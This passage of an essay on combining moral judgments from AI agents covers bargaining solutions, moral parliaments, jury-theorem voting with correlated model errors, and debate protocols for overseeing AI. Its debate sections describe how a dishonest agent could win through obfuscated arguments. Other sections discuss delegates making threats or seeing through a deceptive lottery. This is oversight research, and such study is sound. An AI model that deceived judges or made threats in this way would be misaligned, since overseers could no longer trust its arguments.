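- No other available option is better for someone and worse for nobody.
- Parties in identical positions get identical results.
- Removing an option that would not have won changes nothing.

Weights break the third condition by design. The first condition deals with the problem of scales. If the law's scores triple, its gain triples for every option, so every N rises by the same factor and the winner stays the same. Adding a constant to a party's scores also has no effect, since it cancels out in the subtraction. An arbitrary zero, like the one that decided which hospital room Szabo and Modgil's robot saved, therefore could not affect a bargain.

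The formula assumes that the scores apply to lotteries over the options as well as to the options themselves. The law's agent gives telling the parents a 5, which must mean that it would be equally content with a coin toss between telling the police (10) and doing nothing (0).

### Three ways for the talks to fail

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three kinds of disagreement point, and each leads to a different instruction for the smart home. "Police" again means telling both the parents and the police.

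| If the talks fail | Family gets | Manufacturer gets | Law gets | Result of bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each party gets its worst score | 0 | 0 | 0 | Parents for certain |
| A lottery by weight picks one party's favourite | 4.30 | 4.45 | 6.25 | 68% parents, 32% police |
| The home does nothing | 4 | 10 | 0 | No deal, so the home does nothing |

When every party starts from its worst score, telling the police gives the family no gain and doing nothing gives the law no gain, so N is 0 for both. For telling the parents,

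N = 10^0.35 × 7^0.20 × 5^0.45 ≈ 6.82.

The home tells the parents for certain, because no lottery gives a higher weighted product of the gains. Moving one percentage point of probability from the parents to the police raises the law's gain by 1%, from 5 to 5.05, and lowers the other two gains by 1%. The product falls because the law's weight is 0.45 and the other weights add up to 0.55. Moving probability to doing nothing lowers the product faster. The police would get some probability only if the law had more than half of the weight.

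In the second row, failure means a 35% chance of telling the parents, a 20% chance of doing nothing and a 45% chance of telling the police. The family can then expect 0.35 × 10 + 0.20 × 4 + 0.45 × 0 = 4.30, and the other two figures come from the same sum. The law's agent now rejects telling only the parents, because its score of 5 is below 6.25. However, all three parties can gain from a lottery that leaves out doing nothing. If the home tells only the parents with probability p and the police as well with probability 1 − p, then

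N = (10p − 4.30)^0.35 × (7p − 4.45)^0.20 × (3.75 − 5p)^0.45.

p must be above about 0.64 for the manufacturer and below 0.75 for the law. N is highest when p is about 0.68, which gives the parties expected scores of about 6.8, 4.7 and 6.6.

In the last row, the manufacturer already has its best possible score and would lose from any other outcome, so its agent has no reason to agree to a deal. The home stays silent, although telling the parents would raise the family's score by 6 and the law's by 5. The manufacturer can block every deal despite having the smallest weight. If it had no seat, the other two parties would agree to tell the parents. The manufacturer also chooses the device's default behavior, and doing nothing is a natural choice.

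Stakeholders can find out what the home will do if they fail to agree, but there is no such fact for moral theories, because their bargaining is only a metaphor. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say the task is to choose a disagreement point that makes the method give satisfactory answers, but someone who already knows which answers are satisfactory needs the method less.

Even an option that nobody wants can affect the result. In their example, a grant-maker is torn between two forms of utilitarianism:

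| Proposal | Score if all sentient creatures count | Score if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease, with some harm to animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals for migraine research | −50 | 0 |

Suppose that the credences are equal and that each theory gets its worst score if bargaining fails. Without the rat experiments, the worst scores are 10 and 0, and eradicating the disease wins with gains of 5 and 9. With them, the worst scores are −50 and 0, and cash now wins because its gains of 60 and 10 have a product of 600, compared with 65 × 9 = 585 for eradicating the disease. Including a proposal that should have been rejected outright has changed which one gets the money. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that this can be avoided by ignoring dominated options when working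 out the worst scores. An option is dominated if another is better for at least one party and worse for none.

### Extreme theories and coin tosses

Bargaining resists fanaticism better than averaging does, because a theory can't gain influence by scaling up its scores, but the protection is incomplete. Suppose a theory with 99% credence scores option A at 1 and option B at 0, and a theory with 1% credence scores them the other way round. If both theories would score a failure to agree at 0, the solution is a lottery with a 1% chance of B. But if the first theory would score failure at −200 and the second at 0, the solution is B for certain. The first theory's representative has a weak bargaining position despite the 99% credence, because the difference between A and B is tiny compared with a loss of 200.

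The lottery in that example is no accident. With two options, two theories that disagree about them and worst scores at the disagreement point, let λ be the probability of the first theory's favourite and w that theory's credence. The gains are proportional to λ and 1 − λ, so

N ∝ λ^w × (1 − λ)^(1 − w),

which is highest when λ = w. Each theory gets its way with a probability equal to its credence.

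A good compromise can replace the lottery. If each theory's favourite option scores 1 under that theory and 0 under the other, and a third option scores 0.7 under both, bargaining selects the third option whenever the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. Many people respond to moral doubt in a similar way. For instance, a donor who is unsure whether poverty or animal welfare matters more will often want to give to both.

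Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the formula gets this right for the wrong reason. If the good done is proportional to the money spent, splitting the budget in half and tossing a coin for all of it have the same expected score under each theory, so the formula treats them as equally good. Most people who want to split their donations would not be happy to toss a coin instead.

### One decision or several

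Bargaining can also give different answers depending on which decisions the parties discuss together. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to work against human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in common-sense morality, which score the four combinations as follows:

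| Combination | Utilitarian score | Common-sense score |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund work against extinction | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund work against extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats this as two separate decisions with two options each, the formula's result is a coin toss for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected score is 0 under both theories. She has a one in four chance of killing someone and supporting the homeless, which is terrible under both theories. If she treats it as a single decision, the formula selects letting two people die and funding work against extinction. This scores 9 under both theories, because each loses only on the choice that is minor by its own standards.

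Nobody can plan a whole life at once, though considering everything together is the obvious advice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that any smaller grouping looks arbitrary. Averaging, by contrast, gives the same answer whether issues are decided together or in smaller groups, as long as the theories agree that the issues are separate.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on a combination of the two acts, so she should treat them together. This rule is sensible for people, who can plan only so much and so have a short list of options. It would be less helpful for a smart home, since a program could adopt a plan for every incident it might detect over the next ten years. Someone would still have to say how far ahead it should bargain.

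The 2019 paper tentatively concludes that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. The journal version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, concludes only that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

### Giving each theory its own share

Kaczmarek and colleagues choose the disagreement point by imagining a market. Each theory's representative owns a share of the person's resources equal to her credence in that theory, and spends it as the theory recommends unless a deal with the other representatives would be better by that theory's standards. A donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and 40% in one that favours local soup kitchens therefore splits her money 60–40. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would usually have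 her give it all to one charity. They note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly proportional shares, although no earlier theory of moral uncertainty supports the practice.

Representatives depart from these shares when they can all do better. Suppose a donor is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is gravely wrong. If her representatives spent half the money on fertility treatment and half on contraception, the effects would cancel out. Bed nets against malaria have some value under both theories, so the representatives agree to spend all the money on those.

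Many dilemmas involve nothing that can be divided, so Kaczmarek and colleagues also consider giving each representative a lottery ticket. In their example, 10 giraffes are in one shaft of a flooding mine and 20 canaries are in another. Blocking one shaft saves one group completely, while blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. Under one theory all the animals count equally, and under the other a canary counts as a quarter of a giraffe. With equal credences, a lottery between the two complete rescues has an expected score of 15 under the first theory and 7.5 under the second. Blocking neither shaft scores 18 and 9 (the paper's table has 16 and 8, which would also beat the lottery). Both representatives therefore accept it, although it isn't the best option under either theory.

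### From a sketch to a parliament

The best-known model of negotiation between moral theories is the moral parliament, which Bostrom (2009) sketched in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty*. The LessWrong forum discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* reprints the post. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

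A small delegation can win on an issue it considers vital by giving up its influence on other issues. Bostrom imagines someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. She might give part of her income to research on risks to human survival and otherwise live selfishly.

Newberry and Ord made the sketch more definite, though they still describe it as a family of methods. They favour proportional chances voting, in which each delegate has one vote and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Before voting, delegates may trade votes, suggest new options and agree on compromises. Ten delegates out of 100 can give an option a 10% chance of winning, so even a large majority has a reason to negotiate with them, whereas under plurality voting a theory with 51 delegates could ignore the rest.

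In Kira's parliament, 60 of the 100 delegates would strongly oppose the pie and 10 would strongly oppose the clams, but none would strongly oppose the curry. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry. Their judgment is informal, since they give no scores and no negotiation rules.

The smart home's parliament has 35 delegates for the family, 20 for the manufacturer and 45 for the law. If they all vote for their favourites, the result is the lottery by weight. The manufacturer's delegates could instead offer to vote for telling the parents if 13 of the law's delegates do the same. If the law's delegates accept, telling the parents gets 68 votes and telling the police gets 32, which raises everyone's expected score. This split is also the Nash solution when the disagreement point is the lottery by weight.

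Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament can find compromises that averaging misses. Suppose one theory scores three options at 10, 5 and 1, and another scores them at 1, 5 and 10. No weighting gives the middle option the highest average, yet it may seem the most decent choice. But if the theories have equal numbers of delegates and a lottery over their votes picks the winner, delegates who vote for their favourites can expect 5.5. They would accept the middle option's 5 only if they disliked risk, and Newberry and Ord don't say whether delegates do.

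### A lottery that delegates only believe in

With a real lottery, an option that almost everyone rejects can win. To avoid this, Bostrom and, later, Newberry and Ord have the delegates negotiate and vote as if they believe their votes set each option's chance of winning, when in fact the option with the most votes always wins.

After the deal above, a real lottery leaves a 32% chance that the smart home tells the police. If the delegates only believe there will be a lottery, the home is certain to tell the parents. The law's delegates have then given up 13 votes for a chance that never existed, and they end up with a score of 5, less than the 6.25 they expected without a deal. This deception wrongs nobody if the delegates are imaginary, but if they represent real stakeholders, the losers could fairly complain that the procedure misled them.

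Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate the same choice with a version of the trolley problem. Someone has 10% credence in a theory that requires him to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% in one that forbids it. No compromise is available, so with real lottery tickets there is a 10% chance that he pushes. If he instead does whatever has the highest probability after the bargaining, he never pushes. One of the three authors finds the random version plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive", so the paper leaves the matter open.

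The trick also weakens the protection for minorities. It prevents a tyranny of the majority, as Newberry and Ord say it does, only when the delegates can find a compromise or a trade. In an example from the LessWrong discussion, the parliament faces a single choice between A and B. A is a tiny bit better than B under the slightly more probable theory, but vastly worse under the other. The parliament picks A, whereas a real lottery would have given B nearly an even chance.

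One participant suggested adding fake bills that the delegates would think were real, so that the second group would have something to trade. Another suggested that the delegates negotiate before they know which decisions will come up, so they could insure against the ones they fear most.

Newberry and Ord note that delegates in a real parliament would see through the trick over time, although the author of a thought experiment can stipulate that they don't. A designer who builds the delegates from language models can't assume they will stay fooled, because agents that remember earlier votes could notice that the largest share always wins, and a model might recognise the scheme from its training data.

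### Threats, trades and split delegations

A delegate can gain by threatening to make a failed negotiation worse for others. In the smart home, the family's delegates would normally vote for telling the parents if the talks failed. Suppose they announce that they will vote for doing nothing instead. That would lower their own expected score without a deal from 4.30 to 2.20, but also the law's from 6.25 to 4.50. If everyone believes the threat, the chance of telling only the parents under the Nash solution rises from 68% to about 90%, so the family gains without anyone having heard a new moral reason.

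Bostrom wanted to forbid blackmail but admitted he couldn't fully define it. One response is the market model, which fixes the disagreement point at what each theory recommends doing with its own share, so a representative can't announce a more damaging plan. In a free conversation between language models, a designer would need to separate threats from honest warnings. A useful test is whether the agent would act the same way if nobody were listening, but the transcript may not show that.

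Trading votes lets a parliament respond to stakes. Jenny's utilitarian delegates can agree to let two die if the common-sense delegates agree to fund work against extinction. The usual difficulty is that the votes happen at different times. If the vote on killing comes first, the common-sense delegates get what they want and could then break their promise. A participant in the LessWrong discussion proposed holding all the votes at once, which removes the problem for decisions the parliament already knows about.

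When decisions arrive one at a time, the delegates may have nothing to trade. Newberry and Ord concede that their parliament can then fall into the voting cycles described earlier, or make a series of choices when every theory would have preferred a different series. Grouping more decisions together reduces both problems, but eventually makes the negotiation too complicated to work through. They regard such problems as close to unavoidable for a method that avoids fanaticism. They cite Nick Beckstead's proof that, under uncertainty about facts, any method must be reckless about tiny probabilities, be too timid, or rank options inconsistently across situations.

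Splitting one view into several doesn't give it more influence in a parliament or under the weighted Nash formula. In a parliament, ten variants of utilitarianism with nine delegates each have the same 90 votes as one undivided theory. If the law's weight of 0.45 is split into two weights of 0.225, the Nash formula multiplies x^0.225 by x^0.225, which is still x^0.45.

The market model loses some of this immunity because it uses the unweighted formula, in which credences affect only the disagreement point. With the lottery by weight as the disagreement point, that formula gives the smart home about a 30% chance of telling the police. If the law has two identical representatives, each with half its tickets, its gain counts twice and the chance rises to about 32%. The effect here is small, and Kaczmarek and colleagues call the choice between the two formulas unimportant for their purposes,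 but a designer can remove the effect by using the weighted formula.

None of this helps on a panel with one vote per agent, where splitting a view gives it extra votes, as described earlier.

### Automated Parliaments

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023), in *Automated Parliaments*, designed a moral parliament of AI models, with delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate consists of three models. A generator writes answers that fit the theory, a modifier edits other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores how well an answer fits the theory, from 0 to 1. The procedure has five steps:

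1. All the delegates receive the same question.
2. Each generator writes an answer.
3. Each modifier edits the answer of the delegate before it in a circle, and then passes its version on.
4. The editing continues until every answer has gone through all the other delegates.
5. Every evaluator scores every final answer. A program multiplies each score by the credence in that evaluator's theory, adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest total.

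In one of the paper's examples, twenty people stranded on an island have to share limited food. The virtue ethicist proposes feeding those in need. The deontologist changes this to feeding everyone, with priority for those in need, because everyone has a right to food. The utilitarian keeps that rule and adds that any remaining food should be used to reward productive work.

The designers planned to train the generators and modifiers by reinforcement learning. A generator's reward would depend only on its own evaluator's score. A modifier would earn rewards for fitting its own theory, for a high total score and for producing the winning version. It would get the reward for winning only if its own evaluator's score passed a threshold, so that it couldn't earn it just by scoring well with the other evaluators. Ouwerx and colleagues expected that a modifier with full editing rights might delete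 the whole answer and write its own. A modifier that could only add text might produce contradictions, since no addition makes "pull the lever" acceptable to a deontologist who forbids all killing.

The procedure makes its final choice by a weighted sum of scores rather than by bargaining. The paper says that delegates debate and then vote, believing that votes set each option's odds of being chosen, but the procedure it specifies has no vote, no disagreement point and no way for a delegate to refuse a deal. Any compromise therefore has to come from the editing. Step 5 maximises expected choiceworthiness. The designers set the choiceworthiness scale at 0 to 1 for every theory, which stops an extreme theory from dominating but also assumes that a perfect answer is worth the same under all three theories.

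Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators. People had scored how well answers to moral questions fit each of the three theories. The researchers gave Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 of these items as examples and asked them to score another 20 separately under each theory. For comparison, they asked the same chatbots, without the examples, for a single score to use for all three theories. The loss is the sum of the squared differences from the human scores, so lower is better.

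| Chatbot | Loss with a single score | Loss with three scores and examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4.60 | 2.98 | 35.2% |
| Bard | 12.23 | 3.39 | 72.3% |
| ChatGPT | 10.60 | 3.78 | 64.3% |

The paper's headline figure is the average reduction, 57.3%. The comparison heavily favours the parliament, because a single score can't match three different ones. One example item says lying is acceptable if it prevents greater harm, and its human scores are 0 for deontology, 1 for utilitarianism and 0.3 for virtue ethics. The best possible single score, about 0.43, would still give a loss of 0.53. The researchers introduced the examples and the separate scores together, so the test can't show how much the examples helped.

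The remaining errors are large enough that they could change the decision. A loss of about 3 to 4 over 60 scores means a typical score was off by 0.22 to 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1. In the smart home, telling the parents beats telling the police by 0.715 to 0.45. If the evaluators scored telling the parents 0.25 too low and telling the police 0.25 too high under every view, the home would tell the police. Errors that differ between evaluators would partly cancel out, but three evaluators built on the same chatbot may well make the same mistake.

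## When the winning position is likely to be the right one

With the invented scores and weights, the procedures described so far give different results for the smart home. Counting first choices leads it to tell the police, while the Borda count leads it to tell only the parents. Judging which result is more likely to be right requires some idea of what makes a moral answer right, and philosophers have long disagreed about that.

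### What accuracy could mean

Moral realists hold that some moral facts don't depend on anyone's decision. If the home ought to tell only the parents, this remains true even if every agent and judge concludes otherwise. On their view, a unanimous verdict can be wrong in the same sense that a diagnosis can be wrong when a whole panel of doctors agrees on it. Unlike in medicine, though, no later test reveals the right answer.

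Others think the right answer is whatever a fair procedure yields. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls contrasted a criminal trial with gambling. A fair trial can still convict an innocent person, because guilt doesn't depend on the trial. But if people freely make fair bets, whatever they end up with is fair, because there is no separate standard for the right outcome. Rawls called this pure procedural justice and applied it to the basic principles of a society, not to every moral question. Jürgen Habermas applied a related idea to moral norms in general. He held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a discussion open to all and free of coercion.

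Rawls and Habermas both give little support to letting AI agents stand in for the people concerned. Rawls held that a pure procedure must actually take place, since nobody can work out who should have the winnings without playing the game. Habermas wanted the people affected to talk to each other, rather than have one person guess what the others would say. When an avatar argues for the family, the family hasn't agreed to anything. A simulated debate can at most predict what the family would accept, and it may predict wrongly.

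Still others deny that a dilemma like this one has a correct answer. They can prefer some settlements to others, for example because the losers can live with them or because a later decision can undo them. But they have to explain what they mean by "better". If it is simply a fact that one settlement is better, their view is hard to distinguish from realism.

| What makes an option right | What a proof of accuracy could apply to |
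|---|---|
| Facts that don't depend on any procedure | The verdict itself |
| The result of a fair procedure | Predictions of what the people affected would agree to |
| Nothing, since settlements are only better or worse | Factual and legal premises, such as why the teenager was smoking |

Guarantees of consistency hold on all three views, as does the guarantee that no party to a bargain ends up below its disagreement point. The following proofs about majorities and debates matter most to a realist.

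### Why a majority can beat its members

The Marquis de Condorcet published the jury theorem in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out its assumptions. Each voter chooses between two options, one of them correct. The voters judge independently, and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. Under these conditions, a majority of an odd number of voters is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

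For n voters who are each right with probability p, the chance of a correct majority is the sum, over every majority size k, of

(number of ways to choose k voters from n) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

With five agents that are each right 60% of the time, three, four or five of them must be right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

If five agents judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. With 101 such agents, this rises to about 98%. But if each agent is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 31.7% of the time with five agents and about 2% of the time with 101. So before relying on Condorcet's jury theorem for a moral question, a designer needs some reason to think that the agents do better than chance on that kind of question.

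The 68.3% is an average over all votes, and close votes deserve less trust. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), a majority that wins by d votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d).

If both options were equally likely to be correct before the vote and each agent is right 60% of the time, a 5–0 vote is right 88% of the time and a 4–1 vote 77% of the time. A 3–2 vote is right 60% of the time, the same as a single agent. About 58% of votes among five such agents split 3–2. Adding agents doesn't help if the margin stays at one, since a 51–50 vote is also right only 60% of the time.

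The theorem is also relevant to the choice, described earlier, between voting on premises and voting on the conclusion. Suppose the home must report the smoking only if two premises are true, and each of five agents judges each premise correctly 70% of the time, independently. If both premises are true, the home reports in 70% of cases when the agents vote on the premises, but in only 48% when they vote on the conclusion. If just one premise is true, the home should stay silent, and it does so in 86% of cases with the first method and 93% with the second. Voting on the conclusion favours silence because an agent that wrongly rejects either premise votes against reporting. The better method therefore depends partly on whether it is worse to report wrongly or to stay silent wrongly.

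### How far models make the same mistakes

If five agents are each right 60% of the time and always give the same answer, their vote is also right 60% of the time. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) gives an example from a task with known answers, classifying speakers at city council meetings. Three classifiers built on one model were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right only 87.7% of the time.

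Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how strongly models' errors are correlated, using 174,384 votes from 28 models. The models checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and common misconceptions. On a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means the models share everything that causes their errors, pairs of open models from different families averaged about 0.6. When Li and Hai sampled one model repeatedly, the median was 1.00, and a majority of three samples did hardly any better than a single sample.

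They also derive how accurate a majority can become when the agents share errors. If each agent is right with probability p and the correlation is ρ, the accuracy of an unlimited number of agents approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.6, this is Φ(0.253/0.775) = Φ(0.327), or about 63%. Independent agents of the same quality would approach 100%. Individual pairs of models varied widely, so a designer who measures the correlations can pick a better panel. But after allowing for ability and type of task, Li and Hai found no clear evidence that models from the same family shared more errors than models from different ones. Buying models from several companies may therefore help less than it seems.

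Better models may not solve this either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model picked the right answer. A panel asked about the smart home's legal duties could well fail the same way.

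Shared errors are harder to measure on moral questions, because no one has the correct answers to check against. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) compared the moral judgments of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 with those of human annotators on 500 short cases. On average, a pair of models agreed on 91.2% of the cases and a pair of people on 88.1%. The principles the models chose to explain why an act was wrong also overlapped more, with an average overlap of 0.69 between models and 0.42 between people.

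Agreement alone doesn't show shared error, since two accurate models also agree. But each model departed from the human majority on about 11% of the cases, and each case had only two possible verdicts. Together, these figures imply that when one model departed from the majority, another did too roughly 60% of the time. If the departures had been independent, that figure would have been about 11%. Some of this overlap presumably comes from cases that are hard for everyone. Machidon and colleagues also don't treat the human majority as the moral truth, so the shared departures may sometimes be correct.

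Other studies suggest that models share moral leanings. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found that GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models all favoured care and fairness and rarely chose loyalty or sanctity. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found systematic differences between providers, but most of the models it tested differed from American adults in the same direction. Its samples were small.

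A shared bias can make every agent less than 50% likely to be right on a particular kind of question. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) report in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* that models usually preferred inaction to action in moral dilemmas, more strongly than people did. Most models also leaned towards answering "no", however the question was worded. A panel of such models might answer "no" both when asked whether the home should tell the police and when asked whether it should keep the matter from them, so five votes for "no" would be very weak evidence that "no" is the right answer.

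Measurements like these depend on how researchers present the options. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could affect the answers. Some of the measured agreement may therefore come from models reacting to the format in the same way. This hardly matters for a panel that votes, because shared errors don't cancel out in a vote, whatever caused them.

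### Why a weak judge might reach a hard answer

Voting pools judgments that the voters can already make, whereas Irving and colleagues proposed debate for questions that the judge can't answer, or even check, alone. Two agents state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

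Their example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Under the rules, she must also say how many are in each half, and she answers 15 and 11. These add up to 26, so if the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong too. Bob points to the upper half, which contains only 10. Alice has to split that half in turn, Bob again picks the part with the error, and after about seven splits she is left claiming that a single number, such as 91, is prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and notice that 91 is 7 × 13. About 1,000 splits would be enough to settle the same kind of dispute over all the numbers with up to 300 digits, although nobody could test each number. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no error to point to.

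Ordinary questions can work in a similar way. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. If both agents argue as well as possible, each picks the objection most likely to defeat the other, so the judge can decide from this one line of argument without hearing every reason for and against each place.

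Irving and colleagues make this precise with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge alone can solve the problems in a class called P, where the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If an agent suggests a solution for the judge to check, they can solve the problems in NP. If two agents debate, and the length of the debate may also grow as a power of the question's length, the class becomes PSPACE, which limits memory in the same way but sets no limit on time. The proof uses the fact that any problem in PSPACE can be restated as a game in which Alice and Bob take turns making statements and the judge checks the result. Solving the problem means working out whether Alice can win however Bob replies.

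The theorem assumes that both agents play perfectly, which could take unlimited computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake in the final check. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy for what human judges might achieve. In their only experiment, the agents and the judge were all programs. The judge recognised 59.4% of handwritten digits when it saw six random pixels of each. When two agents arguing for different digits chose the pixels, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time.

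*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) later relaxed the requirement of unlimited computing power. In its protocols, the agent arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing time is limited. But the debaters have to write out the full argument in a form a person could check, so the judge loses the advantage of following only one line of argument.

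### Flaws that nobody can find

An honest agent may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after it appeared in debate experiments.

Suppose x is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Alice, the dishonest agent, claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob knows that but can't tell which one, so he has to guess. Alice then divides the range he picks into ten, and the process repeats. After five rounds, the chance that Bob has picked the range with the factor every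 time is 1 in 100,000, so Alice almost always wins.

In the protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, defends an answer, and Bob, the estimator, only gives probabilities:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice's first reward is larger the more probability Bob gives to her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into subclaims.
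3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. Alice gains if these imply a different probability for the original question, in the direction she predicted, and loses if they point the other way.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the two repeat the process for it.
5. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's probabilities. The rewards grow from round to round, so this one counts most.

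In the example, Bob can say that x is almost certainly not prime and that each of the ten ranges has a 90% chance of containing no factor. These estimates are consistent because he expects exactly one range to contain a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so any range she picks probably contains none, in which case Bob's 90% is off by only 0.1. In the next round he is off by about 0.01. Alice can gain little reward from these errors, and she has already lost most of her first reward by giving an answer Bob thought unlikely.

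The drawback of this protection is that Bob can also assign low probabilities to the steps of a correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can still win if it can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most ρ × ε, for some fairly small number ρ.

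Their example of a stable argument is the claim that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of the studies support it, the majority changes only when a quarter of those studies are wrong, and ρ is 4. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d + 1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096. Training would have to pick up this faint signal, though it would still be much stronger than with random guessing among ten subclaims at each level.

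If no stable argument exists, the prover is at a disadvantage even when it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because an estimator can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. The guarantees also hold only on average over many questions. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but it uses the true answers to construct one, so in practice training would have to find the estimator another way. A version dated July 2026 corrects an error in the original main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability. Nobody has yet shown that the protocol works with language models.

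### Moral questions as debates

Some parts of the smart home dilemma divide into steps that a judge can check. The law's agent might claim that possession is illegal, that the smoking is recreational, and that the law requires a device to report it. The judge can check these claims against the statutes and the sensor log. Eventually, though, the debate reaches a claim such as "the law matters more here than the teenager's future", which can't be divided into smaller claims of the same kind. In the prime example, the two halves add up to the whole. Moral reasons often don't add up this way, because how much one reason counts can depend on which others are present, as in Plato's example of the borrowed weapon. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that debate may not give the right result when considerations don't combine through a simple operation like addition.

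Predictions also cause problems. Irving and colleagues note that their method for checking a long simulation step by step fails if each step involves chance. An agent could describe a police visit, an arrest, a lost university place and years of unemployment. Each event could plausibly follow from the one before, even though the whole chain is very unlikely.

Close dilemmas also produce the least stable arguments. If 51 of 101 equally weighty considerations favour telling the police, the verdict reverses if any one of the 51 actually favours the other side, and ρ rises from 4 in the drug example to 51. The guaranteed reward then almost disappears after a few levels. An agent defending the opposite verdict would have the same problem, so the protocol might give no useful guidance in the cases where people most want help. It is better suited to clearer cases with many independent considerations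 on one side.

The judge's moral starting points matter even more. In both proofs, the human judgment at the end counts as correct by definition. A judge in 1800 might have believed that the suffering of enslaved people doesn't count. An honest agent could trace the case against slavery back to the claim that it does count, and the judge would then rule against that agent. The debate would have found what the judge's values imply. Irving and colleagues ask whether people can be argued out of "initially wrong moral sentiments" and suggest testing whether longer debates reduce known biases. They also suggest using a majority of several judges, but that corrects only errors the judges don't share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic errors in human judgment to future work.

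People sometimes revise their starting points when they see what follows from them. A judge who accepts that pain is bad for everyone may realise that his view of slavery contradicts this. This is an advantage of argument over polling, but only if the judge already holds a better principle and can see that the contradiction refutes his view.

Refutations are harder to recognise in ethics than in mathematics. Multiplying 7 by 13 proves that 91 is not prime. A moral principle is usually challenged with a case where it gives an unacceptable result, but a defender can accept the result, as some philosophers accept that Heiyau should spend nearly all her money on insects. The judge then has to decide whether to reject the principle or accept its verdict on the case. Models may be unreliable judges of this, since in the experiment mentioned earlier they gave way to both valid and misleading moral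 objections.

In a genuine dilemma, there may also be nothing to refute, because both agents can say only true things. For questions without a clear answer, Irving and colleagues have the judge reward an agent that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. In the smart home, an agent could win by showing that neither option is clearly better. The home would still have to do something, but its owners would know that the debate hadn't determined the action. The judge would have to apply this rule sparingly, because if agents could always win by pleading ignorance, debates would never settle anything.

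### Testing accuracy without an answer key

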